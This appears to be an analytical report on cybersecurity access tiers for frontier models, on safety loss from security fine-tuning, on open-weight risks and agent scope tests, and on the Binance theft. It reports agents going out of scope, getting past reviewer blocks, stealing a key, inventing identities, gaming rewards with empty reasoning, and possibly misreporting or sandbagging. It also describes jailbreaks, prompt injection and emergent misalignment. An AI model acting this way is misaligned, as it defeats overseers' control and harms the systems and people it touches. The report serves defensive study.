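Earlier members may also be less well protected. In October, Anthropic told organisations already in Glasswing or the earlier programme that they would keep access to the models they were using under their existing terms, including security requirements. They move to the new tiers for newer models. Older accounts might therefore be easier targets for thieves, and could still give access to a capable model with loosened filters.

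### Insiders

To guard against insiders, Anthropic requires Red Team and Specialized members to carry out background checks, and lets them add only a limited number of people, all from the team named in the application. In the developer console, every administrator of the organisation takes up one of the 75 or 25 places, and if the total exceeds the limit, the whole organisation loses its special access until the number comes back down. This makes the limit hard to ignore, but a company with a full team that appointed one more administrator during a breach would shut out all its testers.

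Anthropic's own systems can count users and reject old keys. Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that background checks, company devices and network controls are in place. A false attestation would give Anthropic a reason to remove the member, but only if someone discovered it.

Defense Access doesn't limit users within an organisation by default or require background checks. Larger customers can restrict it to particular roles or workspaces, and Anthropic advises giving it only to people who do security work. But on the Team plan, access applies to every user, so a small company must set up a separate account for its security staff to follow that advice. Otherwise, its salespeople may get the same loosened filters as its malware analyst.

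A background check also covers only what someone has already done. If an approved tester later turns dishonest, their misuse may look exactly like their normal work. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Like OpenAI's members, these teams confirm only that this is their general practice, and don't have to show the approval for each target.

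### Customers and finished work

By default, members may use the programme only on their own organisation's code, products and infrastructure, or for independent research under its rules. Many security companies earn their living by protecting other people's systems, so Anthropic offers them separate approval for each service or product:

- **Managed service.** The company's own staff operate the model. Customers receive finished work that the staff have reviewed, such as a report or a repaired program, and never prompt the model or see its raw output.
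- **Constrained product.** Customers use a defensive tool that runs the model in the background. They can't direct the model or see its raw output either. Anthropic wasn't accepting these in early October but has since begun to, for Defense Access only.
- **Unconstrained product.** This covers everything else, including tools that let customers write their own prompts. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications.

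Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards something harmful. Somebody who receives only a patch or an alert has much less to work with. Anthropic applies this reasoning to its product Claude Security, which has been able to scan customers' code with Mythos 5 since August. The customer gets a list of findings, each with severity and confidence ratings and a suggested fix, and a person must approve every patch. Running the scan doesn't give the customer access to Mythos anywhere else.

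This is probably the most promising way to reach small organisations, since a hospital or town council can benefit from the strongest model without employing anyone who could pass the checks for Red Team Access. It also prevents most over-refusals for them, because they don't send the model requests that a filter might misread.

Finished work can still help an attacker. A list of severe vulnerabilities in someone else's software shows where to attack it, and a suggested fix shows roughly what is wrong. Anthropic requires managed services to work only on code and systems that the customer owns or operates, and describes Claude Security as a tool for code that the customer owns. The model can't tell who owns code by reading it, because anyone can copy an open-source project and a thief may hold a company's private code. The security company therefore has to check ownership before it runs the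 scan. An attacker who got past that check would still have to build an exploit, but could use an open-weight model to help.

The ban on showing raw output applies to customers, so it does little about an approved user who copies an exploit from a conversation and sells it. Limits on outgoing traffic might stop the exploit from leaving a company computer, and the caps on users reduce the number of people who could send it, but neither would stop a determined user. The rules leave this route the most open of the five, and closing it completely would mean withholding exploits that legitimate testers need.

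Anthropic also rejects some applicants because of where the help might end up. It considers whether someone could divert the model's capabilities or compel a member to hand over access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

### Stored records and confidential evidence

A vendor can detect some misuse only by comparing many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same prompt, hundreds of times if necessary, until a version gets through. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Stored records also help vendors detect stolen accounts. Anthropic's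 *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, which is difficult to detect without looking for abnormal behaviour.

Anthropic normally requires programme members to let it keep their data, for 30 days in the case of Mythos models. No employee can read the conversations by default, but if an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records every access.

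Security teams have good reasons to object to having their conversations stored, since these may contain working passwords and customers' personal data. An intruder who gained access to the stored conversations could learn how to break into many organisations at once. Anthropic may also keep flagged conversations for longer than 30 days, and reviewers may read them. Defenders' conversations are probably more likely than most to be flagged because they look like attacks, so the ones kept longest could easily be those that defenders most want to protect.

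At first, Anthropic did not admit organisations with zero data retention, according to *Cyber Use Case*, the original application form. By July, those that used its API could join by setting up a separate workspace with retention turned on. Organisations that already have permission to use Fable or Mythos without retention can now use every model in the programme that way, but only for internal work.

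The exemption protects evidence, but it removes a safeguard from people who already have looser filters. Anthropic can still screen each request as it arrives, but it can't review a month of requests together to find a pattern. That would make a stolen account at an exempt organisation especially useful to an attacker. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, Anthropic admits only customers who are exempt from retention, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of flagged use that the programme normally requires.

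Anthropic's longer-term answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of these conversations for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, and send alerts to the customer. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations, and the alerts contain no prompts or answers, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic says eligible members of the programme will be able to use the system once it is generally available.

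This should work well against a stolen key, because the customer wants to catch the thief and can quickly tell whether its own staff made the requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer must now have people review the alerts, which may be difficult for a small team during an incident.

Alerting the customer is weaker against insiders and false identities. In most companies, the security team can investigate a suspicious employee in another department, but in this programme the security team is often the one using the model. A dishonest tester might receive the alert about their own work, and a front company certainly would. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores an alert. Since the alerts leave out the conversations, Anthropic could ask programme members for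 a copy of each alert without seeing the evidence they want to protect.

### Evidence of results

Anthropic does not appear to have published how many applicants it has admitted to the programme, how many members it has removed, or how much misuse by members it has found. Claims Journal's report on the October expansion gives no membership figure either. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand.

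Some members have announced that they joined. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, lists announcements by Lyrie.ai and the email security company IRONSCALES in May, and *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports another in August. Secure.com, a security company that announced its own membership in *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*, has published what it calls the first public map of how the industry uses this access. These announcements are weak evidence about the membership as a whole, because companies that sell security products have a commercial reason to advertise their approval, while a bank's internal team has little reason to.

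Between April and July, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, and by October Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added another 5,500. Over 33,000 of the total already carry a rating of high or critical. By Anthropic's estimate, the real figure is at least five times as large, because its survey covered only a limited number of partners. These figures are good evidence that vetted defenders used their access, but the available data count vulnerabilities and can't be used to tell whether anything leaked.

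Even a record of no misuse would be limited evidence that misuse is rare. If Anthropic had monitored all of the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing in June, missed nothing and found no misuse, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, because a rate that high would produce a clean record about one time in twenty. That is three organisations in 200, which would be a lot for a model that can build working exploits.

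There is no published false-positive rate for approved users either. In July, Anthropic said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake, and it offered an appeal process for them and for approved users whose legitimate work was still blocked. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes how a filter interrupted the author's session with Opus 5.5 in September and passed the work to Opus 4.8. By his account, he completed the programme's approval process the same day. He also notes that the filters examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user has never seen may trigger a block. Defenders who work with hostile files will have this problem more often than other users, and Anthropic has not reported how much approval reduces it.

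## What security training does to the rest of a model

Approved users of Claude Mythos get a model with the same training as the public version. OpenAI instead retrained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less and write better exploits. Such training could also change how a model behaves outside security. For example, the model might become easier to trick or start giving dangerous advice on other subjects. OpenAI hasn't published enough about GPT-5.6-Cyber to show whether this happened. The best evidence comes from models that outsiders can fine-tune, or train further on a smaller set of examples.

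### Safety lost in fine-tuning

*CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) is a study by three researchers at the University of Kent, who built a dataset of the same name for it. The dataset contains 54,928 instructions with answers, mostly about attacks. Malware accounts for 35% of it, and phishing and other deception for 25%. The answers describe malicious actions step by step but leave out working code.

The researchers fine-tuned seven open-weight models on this data and scored their safety before and after, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Every model scored lower after fine-tuning on every type of attack tested. For prompt injection, in which text slipped into a model's input overrides its instructions, the score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.95 to 0.15. The models were knowledgeable about security, though, and the best answered 92.5% of the questions correctly in a test of the subject.

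In *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (2025), the same three researchers, ElZemity, Arief and Li, repeated the experiment on four models with a different testing tool. Because they reused their own dataset, this mainly shows that the result doesn't depend on one tool, though they call it independent validation. As a possible remedy, they also had the dataset reworded to keep the technical content but add warnings about misuse, statements of what the law allows and explanations of how defenders use the information. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the models on the new version.

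| Tests failed by Mistral 7B | Before fine-tuning | Original data | Reworded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| Revealing sensitive information | 16.7% | 58.9% | 12.6% |
| Toxic text and malware | 12.4% | 71.8% | 11.9% |
| Malicious requests, profanity and slurs | 8.9% | 50.1% | 5.4% |
| Repeating code meant to attack other software | 14.2% | 63.6% | 10.5% |
| Reasoning puzzles and endless repetition | 21.1% | 64.5% | 7.3% |
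| Misinformation | 16.0% | 74.6% | 20.8% |

The other three models followed the same pattern. But some of these tests have little to do with refusing. The puzzles include questions about prime numbers, and a model that starts failing those has probably become less accurate, whether or not it has become less safe. Fine-tuning may therefore have damaged the models more generally.

It is also unclear how much of the damage came from the attack material, because the researchers didn't fine-tune a comparison model on the same amount of unrelated text. Other work suggests that this would have done some harm too. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attempts to get harmful answers out of Llama 2 and Mistral succeeded more often after fine-tuning on school mathematics, film reviews or ordinary code. Mixing in harmful examples made the problem worse. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites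 similar safety losses in models adapted for biomedicine, finance and law. It says a likely reason is that safety training often affects mainly the first few words of an answer, so further training can easily undo it.

A company that fine-tunes a model for security should expect the model to stop refusing some requests it used to refuse, even if the training data is harmless, and should retest it on subjects far from security.

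The rewording results are more encouraging. Models trained on the reworded data still saw the attack material, but they failed less often than they had before any fine-tuning, except on misinformation. However, ElZemity and colleagues report only failure rates and running times for these models. They say the method preserves technical usefulness, but they report no test of this, or of whether the models became more likely to refuse defenders. The models may also have learned to attach a warning to every answer, which could satisfy some tests without making the rest of the answer safer.

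Over-refusal also hindered this work. The researchers considered GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B for the rewording, but these models either refused to process the material or were impractical to run at that scale. They used DeepSeek-R1 instead, partly because it has fewer safeguards.

### Cisco's Foundation-Sec models

Cisco, which makes network equipment and security products, instead built its open-weight Foundation-Sec models from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to follow or refuse instructions, so it has little refusal behaviour for security training to remove.

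Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) describe in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* how Cisco collected about four terabytes of web pages and filtered them down to roughly 5.1 billion tokens of security text, though Cisco later reported a total of 8 billion. The collection included threat reports and red-team playbooks (Cisco, 2026). The researchers gave extra weight to good material on attackers' methods.

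The model improved most at matching a vulnerability report to the underlying type of programming mistake, scoring 72.0% compared with 63.0% for the original Llama. On two tests of broader security knowledge it did no better than Llama. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell slightly, from 61.7% to 59.3%.

Kassianik and colleagues also tested WhiteRabbitNeo-V2, a version of Llama 3.1 tuned for offensive security work and left uncensored. The 8B version scored within one percentage point of the original Llama on all four security tests. These tests measure knowledge rather than skill at attacking, but the results suggest that a model can stop refusing requests without learning much more about security.

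Cisco then trained two versions that can hold a conversation. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. This second version scored 75.3% on the vulnerability-matching test, ahead of the far larger GPT-5, which scored 72.8%. GPT-5 did much better on questions that require several steps of reasoning about a threat, scoring 64.3% to the Cisco model's 41.1%. Most of the tests are multiple-choice or classification exercises, so they don't show how well either model would handle a real incident.

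Neither version had dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction-tuning. To see how much this mattered, Cisco tested the reasoning model on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests on subjects from hate speech to malware. It tested the model alone, then with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), and then with both the system prompt and a separate filter.

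| Model | Harmful requests refused or handled safely |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat version | 62.75% |
| Foundation-Sec reasoning model, no system prompt | 54.25% |
| The same, with a system prompt | 93.00% |
| The same, with a system prompt and a filter | 98.25% |

Cisco doesn't mention a system prompt for Llama, so the fairest comparison is between the first two rows. The security model without a system prompt mishandled 34 more of the 400 requests than Llama. The security material may not be the cause, since Meta and Cisco each used their own methods to train a base model to converse, and Meta may have put more work into safety.

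The system prompt had by far the largest effect, cutting mishandled requests from 183 to 28 without any retraining, and a security team could adapt the wording to its own work. But HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so the 93% score doesn't measure how often the same instructions make the model refuse defenders. Small differences between these scores also mean little, because Cisco published 92% for the first conversational model in 2025 and 95% for the same model in 2026.

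Yang and colleagues describe a side effect that HarmBench would not detect. When they rewarded the reasoning model for correct answers, it learned to produce them after empty or meaningless reasoning. This would have defeated the model's purpose, because Cisco wants analysts to check how it reached a conclusion. The researchers added a penalty for missing, very short or repetitive reasoning. The penalty made the reasoning look right, but it can't guarantee that the model used that reasoning to reach its answer.

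### Insecure code, with and without a reason

A model that has lost its refusals is more useful to someone who asks for something harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also make a model harmful when nobody has asked for harm. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with ordinary code and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give malicious advice and argue that AI should enslave people when asked questions unrelated to programming.

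After fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, which was open to outsiders, GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, whereas the original model never did. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and that it did not appear when the code in the training examples was secure.

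Betley and colleagues then kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Models trained on these examples did not become harmful on unrelated questions, so the flawed code alone can't have been enough to cause that harm. In the original examples the assistant was sabotaging a user who trusted it, while in the altered ones it was doing what the user wanted. The most natural explanation is that models trained on the original examples learned sabotage as a general way of treating people.

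This is good news for defensive training, which almost has to include vulnerable programs and exploits. If the code alone had caused the harm, every model trained on such material would be suspect. The result also suggests that each training example should include an honest request for whatever the answer contains. A developer who collected vulnerable programs from the web and presented them as ordinary answers to ordinary questions would come close to repeating the harmful version of the experiment. OpenAI presumably trained GPT-5.6-Cyber on exploits that somebody had asked for, which is closer to the security-class version.

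The control doesn't show that the model is harder to misuse, because anyone can mention a security class and get insecure code from a model trained this way. The harm to unrelated behaviour is also a different problem from lost refusals. Betley and colleagues compared their models with one trained to accept harmful requests, which accepted many more of them than theirs did but was much less likely to volunteer anything malicious. The *CyberLLMInstruct* examples also teach a model to accept harmful requests, since the user asks for an attack and gets it. The loss of refusals that the Kent researchers measured is therefore roughly what one would expect, and it doesn't mean that their models had become hostile.

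A developer has to test for the two problems separately. HarmBench would miss a model that refuses harmful requests but gives harmful answers to innocent ones. Such a model might do serious damage to a security team, which will rely on it to review code and recommend changes to live systems.

A later paper, *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, treats the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training, which would make it a more severe form of the loss of safety that follows other fine-tuning. *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026) compared the gradients of individual examples, meaning the direction in which training on each one pushes the model's parameters. In models that had become harmful, the gradients of the insecure-code examples were similar to those of the harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This similarity separated the insecure examples from closely matched secure ones with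 an AUC of up to 0.865, where 0.5 is chance.

That is evidence of a direct link between the code and the unrelated harm, and a developer might use the method to find risky examples that look harmless to a human reader. But the method would make mistakes, and an overly broad filter would also remove useful security material. *Follow the Gradient* also names possible sources of trouble in ordinary data, including records of tools that failed to run. Security agents produce many such records, so a company that trains a new agent on an old one's logs should probably check them.

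### Removing attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, did the opposite of Cisco. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion parameters, and said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights, to limit misuse (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

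Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to carry out tasks. The removal therefore probably applied to that stage. The new model would still have whatever K3 had learned about attacks from its original training.

If the three scores are comparable, post-training raised the score by 57.5 percentage points with the attack material and by 48 without it, so about five-sixths of the improvement came from something other than that material. The obvious explanation is general ability, because somebody who can read unfamiliar code, run it and work out why it fails already has most of the skills needed to exploit it. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for Mythos Preview's skill at security.

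General ability may not explain the whole gain on the hacking test, though. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, the score rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%, a much smaller gain. Scores on the two tests may rise at different rates as a model improves. Some attack material could also have survived the removal, since exploits are hard to separate from detailed bug reports. K3 may also have been unusually weak at exploits for its general ability. The Decoder reports that K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, and connects this with a US official's allegation that Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Fable's filters block most exploit work, so a model trained on its outputs would have had few examples to learn from.

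Removing the material still doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which matters more in a long operation. If an attack needed five steps as hard as the test and each succeeded independently, the full version would complete it about 61% of the time and the reduced version about 35%. But an attacker who could retry failed steps would recover much of the difference, and the reduced version remained far more capable than K3.

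Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) calls Moonshot's account of the reduction unusually frank for a launch post, but points out that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights were public, which Moonshot promised would happen by 4 November. Outsiders could then test the reduced model, but presumably not the version that scored 90.5%, which they would also need to test to confirm how much the removal achieved.

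The reduction may hurt defenders too. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) describes the curbs as a reduction in offensive capabilities, but a team that uses K3.1 Pro to validate vulnerabilities will have to confirm more of its findings by hand or leave them unconfirmed. The model may also be worse at recognising an attack in a log or explaining what a piece of malware does. The hacking score measures only attack, so we can't use it to check this. Cisco's experience gives some reason for concern, because its model got better at classifying vulnerabilities after training on much the same kind of material that Moonshot tried to remove.

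This loss of skill would mainly affect defenders who need an open-weight model because a hosted one blocks their work, which is why Hugging Face's investigators turned to GLM-5.2. An attacker could restore the missing skill by training a downloaded copy. So could a well-funded security company, but a small hospital's security team probably couldn't.

### What a developer can control once the weights are public

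Moonshot's choice makes more sense given that it could not rely on the identity checks and monitoring behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's access tiers. Those controls depend on users going through a service that the company runs. Someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need an account, and their requests never leave their computer. Forkast points out that people can copy the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights and run them on machines without an internet connection.

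System-level safeguards such as filters fail for a similar reason, because whoever runs the model can leave them off. A system prompt is even easier to remove. Cisco's reasoning model handled 93% of harmful requests safely with a system prompt and 54.25% without one, and an attacker who downloads the model can delete the prompt.

Trained refusals stay in the downloaded file and will stop some casual misuse. But fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them by accident, so they are unlikely to stop someone who deliberately trains them away. Knowledge that the developer left out of the training is harder to restore, because the attacker has to supply it. That is the main advantage of removing attack material from the training data of a model that anyone will be able to download, even if the effect is as modest as it was for K3.1 Pro.

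The developer of an open-weight model also can't correct a mistake the way Anthropic did when it gave Fable a stricter filter. If someone finds a dangerous use for the model, the developer can publish a safer version, but the old copies will still work. The UK's AI Security Institute therefore warns, according to The Decoder, that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

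Developers can attach conditions to the use of a model. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a newsletter item, reports that Moonshot released K3 under a restrictive licence. A licence lets the company take legal action against a business that breaks the terms, if it finds out. It won't deter a criminal who is already breaking more serious laws.

An organisation that runs its own copy of a model still has some control over how that copy is used. A hospital, for example, can decide which staff may use it, log every request and add a filter like the one Cisco tested. These measures protect the hospital from its own employees and from an agent's errors, but they don't affect anyone else's copy. Moonshot can also check and monitor the people who use K3.1 Pro through its own service, but once the weights are public, anyone it turns away can download the model instead.

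Open-weight models also limit how long an access tier can keep an ability away from attackers. The AI Security Institute had earlier estimated that these models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. The gap may be wider for exploits, given K3's results. But if it stays at four to seven months, much of the help a vendor now reserves for approved red teams will be available to anyone within a year. Defenders have until then to use their access to find and fix the flaws that attackers will look for.

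## GPT-6 Astra and the Binance theft: keeping a security agent within its authority

To fix flaws before attackers reach them, defenders will probably hand more of the work to agents that run commands and change live systems. Such an agent can exceed its authority on its own, usually while trying to finish a legitimate task, or because an attacker has hijacked it. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, provide evidence on agents that overstep on their own. The following month, thieves used Binance's own AI to help steal $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange.

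### The Critical threshold

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them. A model also reaches it if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

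Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that its training data included some of the vulnerabilities. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 newer vulnerabilities. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

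OpenAI sees two dangers in a model this capable. Malicious people might use it to build exploits or carry out attacks, and the model might take harmful actions that nobody authorised. It can do the latter while an approved defender is using it, or inside OpenAI before anyone else has access, as with the intrusion at Hugging Face. After that intrusion, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring, and did not restart one large run until 28 August.

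To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models wrote the fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected Sol to do badly. But half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so it is less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar kinds of attack.

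A patient attacker could still succeed against a model that refuses 91.5% of the time. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, eight prompts would give about an even chance of at least one success. In ordinary use, OpenAI's filters would block some of those attempts.

### Tests of scope adherence

OpenAI set a trap to test for unauthorised action. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit an assigned target, and hid a second copy of the answer in a nearby service that was out of scope. Breaking into that service took real effort but was easier than the assigned task. With production safeguards off, Sol tried to reach the out-of-scope systems in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

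OpenAI has published slightly different figures for Sol elsewhere. The system card gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort, and the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48%. The company may have used different settings or counted attempts differently. All three sources give zero for Astra.

The system card includes several related tests. In one, a second model has just blocked an action as unsafe and told the agent not to try anything similar. In another, the agent encounters a barrier in its environment, such as an "access denied" error. OpenAI also exposed agents to a message board whose posts encouraged improper acts, such as disclosing private information, and gave them office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions.

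| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to reach out-of-scope systems during a hard exploit task | 56% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a reviewer's block | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Followed unauthorised instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office software | 18.8% | 3.4% |

The improvement is large, and it probably didn't come from training Astra on the tests. OpenAI wrote the tests of blocked actions and warnings after it had finished training the model. It says it also didn't build training exercises around traps like the one in ExploitGym, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra therefore seems to have learned a fairly general habit of respecting limits.

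Astra does not always follow this habit, and it looked for a way past a warning or barrier nearly one time in five. Most of those situations were low-stakes. But a security agent meets barriers constantly, because its work involves locked accounts and access controls.

The zero results don't rule out a low rate of attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of the ExploitGym runs, which implies at least 400 or so runs. Zero attacks in 400 runs would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.7%. The trap also involved only two planted services, in unusually difficult tasks. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that an absence of failures in these tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

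A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in real work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found references to being evaluated in Astra's written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore didn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if the model secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

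Astra did worse in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, whose results OpenAI included in the system card. The institute simulated difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Nothing Astra did could reach a real system. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs. It attacked the suppliers of open-source software, and in some runs it invented identities and first made honest contributions to win developers' trust. When the rules more clearly excluded internet access, it went out of scope in 2 of 500 runs.

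Stating the scope cut violations from 12% to 0.4%. Explicit instructions had a similar effect on GPT-6 Cyber, so naming the permitted targets is an easy and effective precaution. It is not enough alone, because Astra had usually considered the scope before violating it. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Because a team can't rely on the agent to wait for an answer, the software that runs its commands has to hold the action until a person approves it.

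The institute wasn't sure how well its result applies to real systems, because Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation. Awareness of testing could make Astra look too safe in OpenAI's tests and too dangerous in the institute's. The institute also noted that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of scope, so an agent's belief that it is in a simulation is little assurance that it would stay in scope on a real system.

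In its largest test, OpenAI took 54,218 ordinary coding tasks from its own employees and simulated how each model would continue them. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The difference remained when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested. In one of Astra's flagged runs, a user had asked only for help debugging notifications that were arriving twice, but Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

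Astra also drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, though fewer in several other categories. Searching for credentials is a particular worry in an agent that will read incident logs.

### A cancelled model and its successor

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was scrapping it over concerns that researchers had raised in internal tests (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which covered staying within authorised scope and reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

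Either fault would be a problem in a security agent, and together they are much worse. A supervisor can reverse an unauthorised change that the agent reports accurately, but may not discover a misreported one until something breaks. The episode also shows that an agent can become worse at staying within scope from one version to the next, within weeks. A team whose agent has permissions on live systems should therefore repeat its own scope tests before accepting an upgrade.

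GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which, judging by its name, probably covers whether a model is honest about what stopped it from finishing a task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both models Critical for cybersecurity. Sol is the cheaper model, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends it for everyday work, so the Critical rating had spread in eleven weeks from OpenAI's most powerful model to its ordinary one.

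OpenAI tightened its safeguards at the same time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that the company expects them to constrain some vulnerability research and security testing. Better scope adherence doesn't remove the need for such safeguards, because a criminal can still give a harmful task to a model that stays within scope.

### How thieves used Binance's own AI

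On 3 November, Binance said the attackers had spent months reaching the engineers who worked on its wallets, the systems that control customers' cryptocurrency. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) says their methods included a tampered download for developers, a fake recruitment process and internal AI tools. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) describes a single internal AI tool, which the attackers used to get from the engineers' computers to the wallet systems. The unauthorised withdrawals then went on for nearly four hours.

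The theft took place on 29 October. *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (Slashdot, 2026) cites Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, as saying that the company had replenished 98% of the affected assets two days later. This means Binance covered the loss, which is different from recovering the money. Radar Digital puts the amount blocked at $2.85 billion, or about 45% of the total. Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers, according to Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the FBI blamed North Korea.

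Binance's account of the theft gives little support to Eric Schiffer's warning that a wave of AI attacks was coming. *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported the warning the day after the theft, before Binance had explained it. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post in November that only Binance's own AI tool was new, and that the attackers could have done everything else without AI. People have used fake job offers and tampered software against companies for years.

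The tool seems to have been for programming, not security. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) links the theft to employees' "vibe coding", or having an AI write software from requests in ordinary language. The case is still relevant to security agents because what they can reach also matters once the wrong person is directing them.

An attacker can hijack an AI tool by planting instructions in something it reads, or by taking over a computer or account whose orders it accepts. At Binance, the attackers already controlled engineers' computers, so they may not have needed to plant instructions. In that case, better alignment might not have helped much, because the orders would have appeared to come from an authorised engineer. A model trained to be suspicious might have refused some of them, but a cyber-permissive model would probably have refused fewer, which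 is another reason to limit what such a model's tools can do.

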